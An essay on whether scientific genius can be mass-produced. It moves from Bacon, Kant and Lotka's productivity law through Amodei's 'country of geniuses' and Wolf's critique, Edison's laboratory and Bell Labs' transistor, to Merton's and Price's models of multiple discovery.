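# Whether genius and creative insight can be mass-produced

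## The claim about genius and the hope it is set against

People have argued for four centuries over whether scientific discovery depends on rare individuals or on a method that ordinary workers could follow. The question has recently become practical because several AI companies hope to run millions of copies of a system that works at the level of the best living scientists. Whether that would produce more discoveries or only more competent papers depends on what the best scientists do that others don't.

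A genius, as the term is used here, is a person whose contributions to a field are both very rare and very large. Defining genius by results helps avoid disputes about IQ. A breakthrough is a result that changes which questions researchers in a field ask or which methods they use. Answering an existing question can be extremely hard without being a breakthrough in this sense.

In its strongest form, the claim against mass production is that a few people account for most of what matters in science, and that their work follows no procedure anyone, including them, could write down. A factory needs a procedure, so the argument concludes that no factory can produce geniuses or their breakthroughs. The first premise can be checked partly by counting. The second concerns the nature of discovery, and philosophers had argued both sides of it long before industrial laboratories existed.

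### Bacon's compass and Kant's Newton

In *Novum Organum* (1620), part of a larger project called *The Great Instauration*, Francis Bacon proposed to guide the mind at every step instead of leaving it to its own course, so that "the business be done as if by machinery". His method was to start from observations and climb slowly to more general principles, whereas his contemporaries jumped to the general principles at once and argued downwards. In the sixty-first aphorism, Bacon says the method would bring intellects nearly to a level and leave "little to the acuteness and strength of wit". He compares it to a compass, which lets almost anyone draw a good circle, though drawing one freehand takes a steady and practiced hand. He adds that a lame man on the right road outruns a fast one on the wrong road, and that the fast man's speed only takes him further astray. All this was a promise, since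 Bacon himself described the gradual ascent as a way that nobody had yet tried.

Immanuel Kant took the other side in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), which defines genius as "a talent for producing that for which no definite rule can be given". In his account, a genius does not know how his ideas came to him, cannot have more of them at will, and cannot write instructions that would let someone else do the same. So the skill dies with its owner and does not return until nature happens to endow another person in the same way.

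This sounds like the modern claim about great scientists, but Kant was talking about art and explicitly excluded scientists. He argued that a student can learn everything in Newton's *Principia* because Newton could lay out each step from elementary geometry to his deepest results, whereas Homer could not have done that for a poem. Kant concluded that the greatest scientific inventor differs only in degree from the most plodding apprentice. He didn't mean this as an insult, since he thought scientists had the better position because knowledge keeps advancing while art reaches a limit.

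This argument has a gap, and the modern skeptic relies on it. A student's ability to retrace Newton's steps shows that they can be taught once somebody has found them, but not that Newton found them by following a rule. Kant partly concedes this when he remarks how great a mind the discovery took. Someone who thinks that scientific genius can't be manufactured is in effect classing Newton with Homer.

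Even if that move is right, the conclusion no longer follows as easily. Kant's genius dies with its owner because the owner cannot communicate it, which is decisive for human beings but not for software. Nobody can write down the rules by which a large neural network composes a proof, yet the company that trained it can copy the file as often as it likes. The lack of a procedure that can be stated rules out teaching and Bacon's compass, but not duplication. It is still an open question whether any software yet has the right sort of ability to duplicate.

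### How lopsided scientific output is

The first step of the skeptic's claim is that a few people account for most of what matters. A classic piece of evidence comes from Alfred Lotka, an American statistician who counted names in two indexes. He used the 6,891 chemists listed under A and B in *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916, and all 1,325 names in Felix Auerbach's German chronology of physics, which listed only outstanding contributions up to 1900. In *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, Lotka (1926) found that in both indexes the number of people with n contributions falls roughly as 1/n². For every 100 people with one contribution, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

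| Contributions | Inverse-square rule | Chemists | Physicists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

*People with each number of contributions, per 100 people with one, worked out from Lotka's counts.*

The rule also determines the share of people who contribute exactly once. The shares must add up to one, and the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so the share of one-time contributors is 6/π², or about 61%. Lotka found 57.9% for the chemists and 59.2% for the physicists. The slopes he fitted, 1.89 and 2.02, are also close to 2.

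How much does this concentrate? Adding up Lotka's table for the physicists gives 3,398 entries in all. The 55 people with ten or more entries, about 4% of the names, hold 28% of them, which is more than the 784 one-time contributors hold together. But it takes roughly the top 13% to reach half. That is very unequal without being the work of a handful. (The true concentration is surely greater, since the many physicists who never made Auerbach's list count for nothing here.)

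Lotka's law doesn't prove that talent is rare, though it gets quoted as if it did. A count gives a paper that founds a field the same weight as one that corrects a boiling point. Auerbach's chronology partly accounts for quality by being selective, but each entry still counts the same. Lotka also credited every joint paper to its senior author. Emil Abderhalden, the most prolific chemist in the sample, had 346 contributions in ten years, and Lotka pointed out that no one produces that much unassisted. He warned that the shape of such a curve reveals little or nothing about its cause. Large differences in ability could produce it, but so could a process in which each success brings the money, students and attention that make another success more likely, even among people of equal ability.

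*A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, by cpwalker, reports a recent finding by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans that scientists who adopt AI methods publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics that scientists study shrinks by 4.63%. Anyone who measured genius by output would have to call this a large increase in genius, despite the narrower range of topics.

### A country of geniuses, or of yes-men

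Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the hope its best-known phrase in October 2024, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory experiments. The "country" would be made up of millions of instances of such a model, run on the computers that trained it at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, each working alone or in a team. In January 2026 Amodei asked readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* to picture 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing in about 2027, though he allowed that it could take considerably longer.

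Amodei's argument starts from the skeptic's own premise. He thinks that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of his examples are tools, such as CRISPR for editing genes and optogenetics, which makes a neuron fire when light shines on it. He guesses that many more talented, creative researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He gives several reasons. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people more than once, which suggests skill rather than random search. Scientists often could have made them years earlier. The successful projects were often scrappy side ventures, so money was not the limiting factor. He adds that many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many minds could pursue them in parallel.

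From this he estimates that 50 to 100 years of biological progress could happen in 5 to 10. He is very skeptical that a century of progress could happen in one year, because cells take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others. Missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems and the rules on clinical trials also slow progress, and no amount of intelligence can remove all these limits.

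Amodei's first reason has the same problem as Lotka's curve. Repeated success could reflect skill, but it could also mean that a first success makes a second more likely. His point about delay is stronger, though Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts and distributes AI models, interprets the delay differently in his March 2025 reply, *The Einstein AI model*. Wolf agrees that rare breakthroughs, perhaps one or two a year, account for most scientific progress, and he also uses the example of CRISPR. Biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s as part of the immune system of bacteria, but about 25 years passed before anyone proposed it as a general tool for editing genes. Amodei takes this delay as evidence of how much people who are better at making connections could discover, while Wolf thinks it shows that plenty of clever, well-informed people failed for 25 years to ask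 whether CRISPR might have other uses.

Wolf thinks that more cleverness of the kind current models have would not have helped. He had been a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, but when he started a PhD he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher, and he suspects that being good at school was part of the reason. He argues that AI developers train and test their models as schools do, on hard questions with known answers, and will therefore get "a country of yes-men on servers". He thinks an Einstein has to ask questions that contradict the textbooks and that nobody else has thought of or dared to ask. One man's school record and some anecdotes about Edison and Einstein are weak evidence for a general law of creativity, but his observation about how developers score models doesn't depend on them.

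Wolf also wrote that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, a claim that now looks outdated. By early 2026, as cpwalker recounts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had spotted a formula for collisions between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, that physicists had missed in 40 years of study. The physicist Zvi Bern said that the ideas were not revolutionary, but that it was revolutionary for a machine to have them. His view of the ideas roughly matches how the result would be classified under Wolf's main distinction.

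Wolf is unusually explicit about what would prove him wrong. He proposes to test a model on a recent discovery that it cannot have read about and see whether it begins to ask the right questions. He admits that this is hard to arrange, since developers train models on nearly everything that people have written. He also said in advance what would not count, such as "move 37", the surprising move that the program AlphaGo made against a Go champion in 2016. He thinks it was still a top student's answer to a problem already defined by the rules of Go. The equivalent of Einstein would be inventing Go, a comparison that he repeated to Fortune (2025). In mathematics, he expected models to produce proofs more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, and said that these would not count either. He would count a link between distant areas that opens a new field. So the AI proofs of 2026 don't refute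 him merely by being hard or beautiful, and because he set this standard beforehand, he can't be accused of moving it. But researchers can take decades to decide whether a new area was fruitful, so a refutation could come long after the discovery itself.

Amodei offers no comparable test, but his forecast implies one. If millions of copies of a model that met his definition worked for ten years, and discoveries on the scale of CRISPR still came once or twice a year, he would be wrong. A missed date would be much weaker evidence, because he could answer that no model had met the definition yet. In February 2026, again as cpwalker reports it, Amodei gave 90% odds of the country of geniuses within ten years. He put about 5% on failure because skill learned on tasks with checkable answers might not fully carry over to tasks whose results are hard to check. Choosing a good question is about as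 hard to check as anything in science. So Amodei's forecast already allows for Wolf's objection, at about 5%, whereas Wolf treats it as what will happen if current trends continue.

Neither of them holds the strong claim that this section began with. Wolf thinks that developers reward the wrong thing, but he doesn't say that rewarding anything else would also fail.

### What "mass-producing genius" can mean

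Part of the confusion comes from the phrase, which covers at least three projects. One is to copy a single able mind, which is Amodei's plan and which no one could attempt until there was software worth copying. Its particular risk is that the copies will all think of the same thing, which would make ten of them little more useful than one. Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at Tesla, complained in October 2025 that a model that gives a reasonable comment on a book chapter will give much the same comment if asked ten times.

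A different project is to produce more exceptional people, by finding them early, training them or, as some have proposed, breeding them. These people would still differ from one another. The remaining project, Bacon's, is to get the results without exceptional people, through a method or an organization that ordinary workers can operate. If several scientists often make the same discovery at about the same time, that is some evidence that the discovery did not depend on any one of them.

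The strong claim denies that any of this can work, and it may well be right about one project and wrong about another. A school that raised brilliant children would tell us nothing about whether a thousand copies of one program are worth more than ten. To compare a workshop, a school and a data center at all, one has to put the same questions to each of them:

1. What did people set out to reproduce: one mind, a supply of such minds, or a type of result?
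2. Who chose the problem? Problem choice means deciding which question is worth working on and what would count as an answer, and researchers often call skill at it "research taste". Where a person picked the question and a machine answered it, Wolf's objection survives.
3. How did anyone judge success? Papers are easy to count and a computer can check a formal proof, but neither shows that a field has changed direction. Novelty is not enough either, since, as Kant observed, there is also such a thing as original nonsense.
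4. Could they repeat the result at will? One success may be luck, or may have used up the only problem of its kind. A production line has to deliver again on the next order.

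## Edison's laboratory and the industrial research that followed

The first deliberate attempt to produce inventions on a schedule began in the spring of 1876, when Thomas Edison, aged 29 and known for his improvements to the telegraph, opened a laboratory in the New Jersey village of Menlo Park. *New Light on Edison's Light*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that he promised to turn out a minor invention every ten days and "a big thing" about twice a year. The Thomas A. Edison Papers, a Rutgers University project that studies his records, gives the interval for minor inventions as six weeks. Like Bacon, Edison wanted a steady supply of results. He had no plan for producing other inventors like himself, and the laboratory turned out to depend heavily on him.

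### How Menlo Park worked

By the spring of 1878 Edison employed 25 men, including four experimenters, six machinists, a patternmaker and a bookkeeper. For his work on electric lighting he added chemists, a glassblower and Francis Upton, a physicist who had studied in Berlin under Hermann von Helmholtz. The staff peaked at 50 to 60 in 1880, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Expanding the Laboratory*, and most of the experimenters had learned on the job. With his own machine shop, chemical stores and library, Edison could build, test and alter devices much faster than inventors without them, and have several teams doing so at once.

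Wilson Howell's job shows the system at its most factory-like. Edison told him to find an insulation for underground cables and sent him to the library. After two weeks there, Howell had a list of materials. He ordered them all, and within ten days he had filled a chemist's laboratory with small kettles of boiling compounds. He used the partial successes to choose the next trials. According to the Edison Papers, experimenters had to draw and sign every experiment in a notebook, and everyone filled out timesheets so that Edison could bill the right backer.

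But Howell did not decide that the cables needed insulating. In the early years nearly every suggestion came from Edison, and the men sometimes waited idle for hours for his advice. Upton wrote to his father that the shop closed in the evenings when Edison was sick, because the work was only a few days behind him. Edison delegated more once he had about sixty employees, but he still set the general idea of each task.

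### The search for a filament

An incandescent lamp produces light by passing current through a thin conductor, the filament, until it glows. Inventors had been trying to make a practical one for forty years, but their filaments melted or burned up. In September 1878 Edison saw a display of arc lights, which were far too bright for a house, and decided that he could make smaller electric lights for homes. Within days he announced that he had the answer, which was a regulator that would cut the current whenever a platinum filament came close to melting. According to the historian Paul Israel, who directs the Edison Papers, Edison got the idea by treating the lamp as a kind of telegraph instrument. In a November letter quoted by Today in Science History's *Thomas Edison Quotes on Invention*, he wrote that in all his inventions the first step was "an intuition—and comes with a burst", followed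 by months of labor. He was still designing regulators at the time, but he had given them up by the end of the next summer.

Edison's better idea came from thinking about the cost of copper. A lamp of power P at voltage V draws a current I = P/V, and the wires feeding it, with resistance r, waste I²r as heat. For the same power, raising the voltage tenfold cuts the current to a tenth and the waste to a hundredth, so wires with a hundredth of the copper waste no more than before. The lamp's own resistance, V²/P, then has to be a hundred times higher. Rival systems used low-resistance lamps and would have needed enormous conductors. The Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Conceiving the System* explains that Edison had concluded by November 1877 that high-resistance lamps suited circuits in which each lamp could be switched separately, though it is unclear when he first saw the saving in copper. Either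 way, he reached the requirement by reasoning about a whole lighting system, and testing filaments would not have revealed it.

The laboratory then spent most of a year trying unsuccessfully to make platinum meet the requirement. Edison studied heated filaments under a microscope and concluded that gases absorbed by the metal were part of the problem, so he had his glassblower improve the vacuum pumps. Platinum was also too expensive, so he wrote to mining districts and American ambassadors in search of more, and four of his men worked on extracting it from gold mine waste. The search was thorough and well organized, but Edison soon abandoned platinum.

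A better vacuum made carbon worth trying again, since carbon burns up only if oxygen reaches it. The laboratory had plenty of lampblack, a carbon soot that Edison used in his telephone transmitters, and he saw that it could be rolled and coiled like wire. His assistant Charles Batchelor tried for two weeks to make coils from it but failed. In the early hours of October 22, 1879, the staff tried a piece of carbonized cotton thread. Its resistance started at 113 ohms, and it burned for 13½ hours before they raised the current, which cracked the bulb an hour later. The Edison Papers record that five days later Batchelor carbonized twenty other materials, including cork, coconut shell and fishing line. By mid-November the best filament was a horseshoe of charred cardboard. The famous lamp that burned for forty hours does not appear in the laboratory's records.

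The popular picture of Edison trying everything until something worked describes only the last stage of the search. Batchelor could work through a list because Edison had already settled on high resistance, a near-perfect vacuum and carbon. Math Blog takes the opposite view, that breakthroughs generally owe more to vast amounts of trial and error than to exceptional minds. Its best example is the atomic bomb, for which chemists and physicists cast more than 20,000 usable explosive charges while developing one component. That's a fair correction to stories about flashes of insight, and if trials were all that mattered, a large enough laboratory could produce breakthroughs just by running enough of them. At Menlo Park, though, a year of trials on platinum produced no usable lamp, and the first promising one came within weeks of the return to carbon.

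### The target and the patents

Edison's patents allow a rough check on his schedule. The Edison Papers list them by the date he signed each application, which is the closest available date to when he made the invention.

| Period | Successful applications signed | Days per application |
|---|---|---|
| 1872 (Newark) | 38 | 10 |
| April–December 1876 | 11 | 25 |
| 1877 | 20 | 18 |
| 1878 | 14 | 26 |
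| 1879 | 14 | 26 |
| 1880 | 60 | 6 |

*Edison's successful US patent applications, counted from the Edison Papers' list.*

Edison's promise of one invention every ten days would have meant about 137 by the end of 1879, but he signed only 59 successful patent applications in that time. According to the Edison Papers, he also filed an estimated 500 to 600 unsuccessful or abandoned applications over his career, against 1,093 that succeeded. Raising the 59 by half to allow for these still leaves him well short. He did meet the gentler version of the promise, a minor invention every six weeks.

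The row for 1872 complicates the case that the Menlo Park laboratory made Edison prolific. Four years before it opened, working out of machine shops in Newark, he was already signing a patent application about every ten days, a rate he didn't reach again until 1880. By then he had a working lamp and a much larger staff, and judging by their titles, 33 of that year's 60 patents concern the lamp or the carbon inside it. The organization was very good at producing further inventions around a central one it already had.

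Big things came more slowly. Edison's schedule called for about nine by the end of 1880, but the Edison Papers credit Menlo Park with three major achievements: a telephone transmitter, the phonograph and the system of electric light and power. The phonograph, the most surprising of the three, came out of experiments on recording telegraph signals. In 1921 Edison said that he took about seven years on average to perfect a thing. He had opened a far larger laboratory at West Orange in 1887, and in 35 years there he developed a motion picture camera and a storage battery, among other things, but he never matched the pace of his five years at Menlo Park. His age and his other businesses may explain part of that. Still, his record at West Orange counts against the idea that a bigger laboratory with the same genius in it yields proportionally more.

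### Schumpeter's prediction and the transistor

Companies soon wanted laboratories that did not depend on a single owner. Kopczynski traces the first steps to Germany, where the Patent Act of 1877 encouraged firms to set up their own laboratories and put inventions under the company's name. *Inventing modern invention* (2024) reports that in the United States, the telephone company AT&T's Bell Labs and DuPont's Experimental Station came to employ hundreds of researchers with doctorates.

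The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that innovation was being reduced to routine. He wrote that teams of trained specialists now "turn out what is required and make it work in predictable ways", and that firms could calculate much that "had of old to be visualized in a flash of genius". He was writing mainly about entrepreneurs, whose function was to push new things through against resistance, and he expected them to become obsolete much as generals had become office workers. If he was right, industrial companies had carried out Bacon's project by the 1940s. But in writing "what is required", he assumed that somebody already knew what that was.

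The transistor, which Bell Labs produced five years later, is a good test because the organization knew what it wanted. Telephone exchanges relied on vacuum tubes, which burned out, and slow mechanical switches. Mervin Kelly, who ran research at Bell Labs, wanted a solid device to replace them, and in 1945 he set up a group of physicists, chemists and engineers to study solids. Michael Riordan and Lillian Hoddeson describe what followed in *Crystal Fire* (1997).

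William Shockley, one of the group's leaders, already had a design based on his calculation that an electric field applied to a thin layer of semiconductor, a material such as silicon or germanium, would control how much current it carried. His colleagues built the device, but it had no measurable effect. In 1946 John Bardeen, a theorist whom Bell Labs had just hired, proposed that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the interior from the field. The group then stopped trying to build an amplifier and studied surfaces instead. Late in 1947 Walter Brattain, an experimenter, and the chemist Robert Gibney found a way around the shielding by using a liquid that conducts electricity. After a month of improvised variations, Brattain and Bardeen pressed two gold contacts, a few hundredths of a millimeter apart, onto a piece of germanium. A small signal at one contact controlled a larger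 one at the other.

The current at the first contact was injecting positive charge carriers into the germanium, which increased the flow to the second contact. Shockley had designed for a different effect. He had once been rejected from a famous study of gifted children, and he resented missing the decisive experiment. Within weeks, working mostly alone, he devised the junction transistor, which proved much more practical to manufacture.

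Bell Labs, funded by AT&T's telephone monopoly, gave Bardeen, Brattain and Shockley a goal, salaries, years to work, unusually pure germanium, and a chemist down the hall. The three men explained a failure, decided to pursue it, and invented two devices that nobody had specified. Schumpeter was therefore right about the setting and the later manufacturing, but the invention itself was not "predictable." The case that the three men were irreplaceable is also imperfect, since Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working near Paris, independently built a similar device in 1948.

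Unlike most laboratories, Bell Labs repeated its success. Its staff produced Claude Shannon's theory of information, the silicon solar cell and the Unix operating system. But Kelly and his successors could not produce such breakthroughs on demand. Two Bell Labs radio astronomers discovered the afterglow of the Big Bang while trying to get rid of noise in an antenna.

### The sixty-one inventions

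In *The Sources of Invention* (1958), John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman tried to find out how much invention came from laboratories in general. They wrote histories of 61 inventions that they considered among the most important of the twentieth century, and traced more than half to individuals who worked under their own direction with very limited resources. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, which uses the result to argue against a leading role for government in research, lists air conditioning, the automatic transmission and Bakelite among the inventions by individuals.

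If the count is right, Schumpeter announced the end of the individual inventor too early. Nelson (1959), in a survey of the economics of invention, thought uncertainty was the reason. Established firms often failed to see how radically new inventions could make money, and radio and the jet engine needed new companies. Independent inventors could also choose their own problems. Invention & Technology's *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?* contrasts this freedom with the position of scientists in industrial and government laboratories.

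The sample has several weaknesses. It was chosen by judgment, since no complete list of important inventions existed, and it leaves out atomic energy, probably the strongest single case for organized research. The inventors it classes as individuals include university scientists, such as the discoverers of insulin, who had no corporate employer but did not work alone. Crediting whoever had the first workable idea also plays down the development that followed. Chester Carlson invented xerography on his own, but a research institute and a company then spent more than a decade turning it into an office copier.

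Individuals' share of important inventions should be compared with their share of all patents. *Independent Inventors in an Era of Burgeoning R&D* reports that patents granted to individuals outnumbered corporate ones until the early 1930s and made up nearly half of the total through the 1950s. Many of the 61 inventions date from the years when individuals still received most patents. If individuals had about half of all patents and a little over half of the important inventions, they were about as good as corporate laboratories at producing important ones, but not obviously better. That is a weaker claim than the book's admirers make, though it still counts against the view that laboratories had made individuals unnecessary. Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman themselves warned against reading too much into statistics that favored big firms. *Research in the Industrial Corporation*, in their 1969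 edition, points out that an industry dominated by a few large companies may advance quickly because those companies take up innovations made by smaller ones.

Later research with much larger samples is less favorable to the lone inventor. In *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (2010), Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming compared more than half a million patents and found that people working alone, especially those outside any organization, were less likely to produce very highly cited patents and more likely to produce worthless ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of importance. The patents also come from a later period than most of the 61 inventions, so the earlier finding and this one could each be true of their own time.

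### What the laboratories had to hire

By then the great corporate laboratories were shrinking. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and colleagues describe the change in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (2020). In the 1960s DuPont's central research department published more articles in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined. But between 1985 and 2015, the share of American business R&D spending that went to research rather than development fell from about 30% to below 20%. Large firms increasingly left research to universities and bought inventions from start-ups.

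Companies had reasons beyond poor results to cut back their laboratories. Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer found in a 2021 study that companies do less research when their rivals make use of it, since the rivals then take some of the profit. AT&T could tolerate this while it was a monopoly, but the government broke it up in 1984. Output per researcher has also fallen in many fields, which makes the expense of any laboratory harder to justify. Arora and his co-authors think the new division of labor has a drawback, because universities rarely combine the range of specialists and the practical focus that a place like Bell Labs had. If so, even the parts of the system that managers understood were hard to sustain without a suitable business to support them.

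Companies learned to reproduce those parts (the equipment, materials, records, technicians and mixture of disciplines) in one laboratory after another, but they recruited the people who decided what to do with a failed experiment. It would be circular to call Bardeen exceptional because of the transistor and then credit the transistor to an exceptional man, a habit of reasoning that Math Blog complains about. But his later work provided a second test. He left Bell Labs for the University of Illinois in 1951, after Shockley had shut him out of the work on junction transistors. In 1957, he, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold metals, which had puzzled physicists since 1911. This won him a second Nobel Prize in physics, and nobody else has won two. Bell Labs still had the laboratory where he had worked on the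 transistor, but it could not make another Bardeen and had to keep competing with universities for people like him.

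## Discoveries made by several people at once

Like the transistor, the electric lamp had more than one set of inventors. Joseph Swan in England and Alexander Lodygin in Russia developed lamps that rivaled Edison's. Sociologists call a discovery a "multiple" if two or more people make it independently at about the same time, and a "singleton" if only one person or team makes it.

If nearly all discoveries were multiples, no scientist would be indispensable, and Bacon's project would look much more promising. Testing whether nearly all are multiples requires a fair sample of discoveries and a rule for deciding which of them are the same, and both are hard to get.

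### Collecting the cases

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known early list of discoveries with more than one independent claimant in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They found 148 in histories of science and technology, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace).

The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, quoted in Simonton's *Creativity in Science* (2004), thought it no coincidence that three botanists rediscovered Mendel's laws of inheritance within a few months in 1900. He claimed that biologists were bound to discover the laws then and could not have done so earlier. But Mendel had discovered them a generation earlier. He published them in 1866, and other biologists took little notice.

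Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, made the case more carefully in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and Elinor Barber studied in detail 264 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one scientist. Most had two discoverers, but two had nine. Merton included rediscoveries made years later if the second scientist didn't know of the first. For example, Henry Cavendish left many of his results unpublished, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* notes that others later made the same discoveries independently.

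Merton proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that more than one person or team would make them independently. On this view, most singletons, the discoveries made only once, would have been multiples if a second team had not read the first team's paper and dropped its project. He pointed out that scientists worry a lot about priority, which suggests that they expect rivals to be close behind. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments, but it shows only what scientists believe about their rivals.

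A worse problem is that no list of discoveries could refute Merton's hypothesis if two discoverers confirm it and a lone discoverer counts as a forestalled multiple. Merton half admitted this when he called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", in a phrase quoted by *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014). Testing it would require records of the work that others had under way when they were beaten to a discovery.

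### When two discoveries are the same

The number of multiples also depends on how loosely one describes a discovery. The anthropologist Leslie White said that inventing the steamboat was just a matter of putting a boat and an engine together, which an ape could do. As Simonton recounts, the usual candidates for its inventor are Jouffroy, Rumsey, Fitch and Symington. Rumsey's boat moved by squirting water out of the stern, whereas Fitch's early boat had steam-driven oars. These count as at least two inventions unless the invention is defined as broadly as "a boat that moves by steam".

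It is also hard to tell whether several people discovered the same idea. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn named twelve men who had grasped important parts of the conservation of energy between about 1830 and 1850, but he found that hardly any two of them had said the same thing.

In at least some fields, multiple discoveries still occur under a stricter definition. *Re-inventing Willis*, which traces a family of statistical models, counts a rediscovery only if someone reached the same result by the same mathematical route, yet almost everything in its table has more than one discoverer. Branching processes, which describe how a family name or a chain reaction spreads or dies out, go back to Bienaymé and Cournot in the 1840s. Others later rediscovered them, including William Shockley, before his work on transistors.

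Apparent simultaneous discoveries also need to be checked for independence. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes an automated search for papers that had nearly the same influence on later research. Of 80 papers that the researchers annotated, 64 looked like simultaneous discoveries, but only 34 were independent. In the other 30, the same authors had spread one finding over several publications. *The survival of scientific stylization* (2023), which compares the writing in pairs of twin papers, avoids this mistake by requiring each pair to come from different teams and the same publication year.

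### Merton's account of genius

Merton still thought that genius exists. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) defines a genius as someone whose discoveries others would eventually have made, though it would have taken a considerable number of people to make them all.

Merton's main example was the physicist Lord Kelvin. Merton and Barber went through some 400 of Kelvin's 661 papers and addresses and found him acknowledging at least 32 discoveries that other scientists, 30 in all, had also made independently. Kelvin did by himself what otherwise took thirty people, and if this holds generally, a large enough team can replace a genius.

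Merton's count doesn't fully establish this. The thirty scientists included Helmholtz, Stokes, Poincaré and Rayleigh, so the count is partly evidence that one genius can replace another. Merton found only 32 multiples in 400 papers, or 8 per 100, and had to assume that substitutes existed for the rest. A man who publishes 661 papers will also duplicate other people's work more often than one who publishes six, whatever their abilities.

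Merton was more cautious than Kroeber about calling discoveries inevitable. He observed that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many scientists are needed, or how able they must be, to make a solution likely within a given time. For this reason he defended duplicated effort on hard problems. Extra teams raise the chance that someone succeeds, and a second announcement makes other scientists more likely to notice the discovery, as they finally did with Mendel's.

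If n teams work on the same problem and each has an independent 10% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten teams and 88% for twenty. If every team thinks alike and fails for the same reason, as copies of one model might, that chance stays at 10% however many teams there are.

### Price's apple pickers

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that multiples would be common even if people made discoveries at random. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. One man reaches for some of the apples, several men reach for the same apple in other cases, and no one reaches for the rest.

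If many people each have a small, independent chance of making a particular discovery, the number who make it approximately follows a Poisson distribution. With a mean of μ discoverers, the probability of exactly k is μᵏe^(−μ)/k!. Price's orchard has as many men as apples, so μ = 1, and the probability that nobody picks a given apple is 1/e, or about 37%.

| Discoverers | Expected per 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton and Barber's cases |
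|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

*Price's chance model with a mean of one discoverer, beside the 264 multiples that Merton and Barber studied.*

In this model, scientists miss 37% of possible discoveries, make 37% once and make 26% more than once. About 42% of the discoveries they make are therefore multiples. Despite the missed discoveries, anyone who saw only the multiples might conclude that discovery was inevitable. A scientist who makes a discovery has a 37% chance of being the only one to make it.

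The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the model on the historical lists. *Abstracts 1-199*, his summaries of his own papers, reports that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all of the variation in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that discoveries are so improbable that many attempts fail completely, and that neither the "great genius" theory nor social determinism holds up. A later analysis of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors most strongly supported chance as the explanation, followed by the spirit of the times.

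Missed discoveries can't be counted, so μ has to be estimated from the multiples alone. A rough estimate comes from the ratio of triplets to doublets, which is μ/3 in a Poisson distribution. Merton and Barber's 51 triplets and 179 doublets give μ ≈ 0.85, which would mean that scientists missed about 43% of what they could have found. Simonton thought that historians also overlook many multiples, especially those with few discoverers. If so, the true μ is lower and the share missed is higher.

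"Chance" here doesn't imply that talent is irrelevant, because the model doesn't specify how the chances are divided.

Suppose that 100 scientists work on a problem. If each has a 1% chance of solving it, the probability that nobody does is 36.6%. Now suppose that ten of them are more able and have a 5.5% chance each, while the other 90 have a 0.5% chance each. The average number of solvers is still one, and the probability that nobody solves it is 36.2%. The number of multiple discoveries would be almost the same in both cases, although in the second a tenth of the scientists make more than half of the discoveries. Frequent multiple discoveries are therefore compatible with large differences in talent, and counting them can't show how large those differences are.

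The model's one failure is that it predicts about one case with six or more discoverers, whereas Merton and Barber had eleven. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), which adds two modern datasets to the historical lists, finds that the number of discoverers follows a power law, with far more cases of many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. It also finds that the discoveries in a multiple are not independent. One likely reason for the excess is that μ differs between problems, with a few attracting many researchers and most attracting almost none.

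### Twins and scoops

The lists can't show how common multiples are, because their compilers went looking for multiples. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that start from all the work in a field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk per project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found independent discovery in 2.9% of cases. For American patents, the rate was about 0.02%.

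These rates are far below 42%, mainly because they cover ordinary research as well as famous discoveries. In Price's model, a rate of 2.9% implies a mean of about 0.06 discoverers per possible result, and scientists would miss 94% of those results. This estimate shouldn't be taken literally, since researchers often avoid problems they know others are working on, but it shows how little we can infer about other discoveries from the famous cases.

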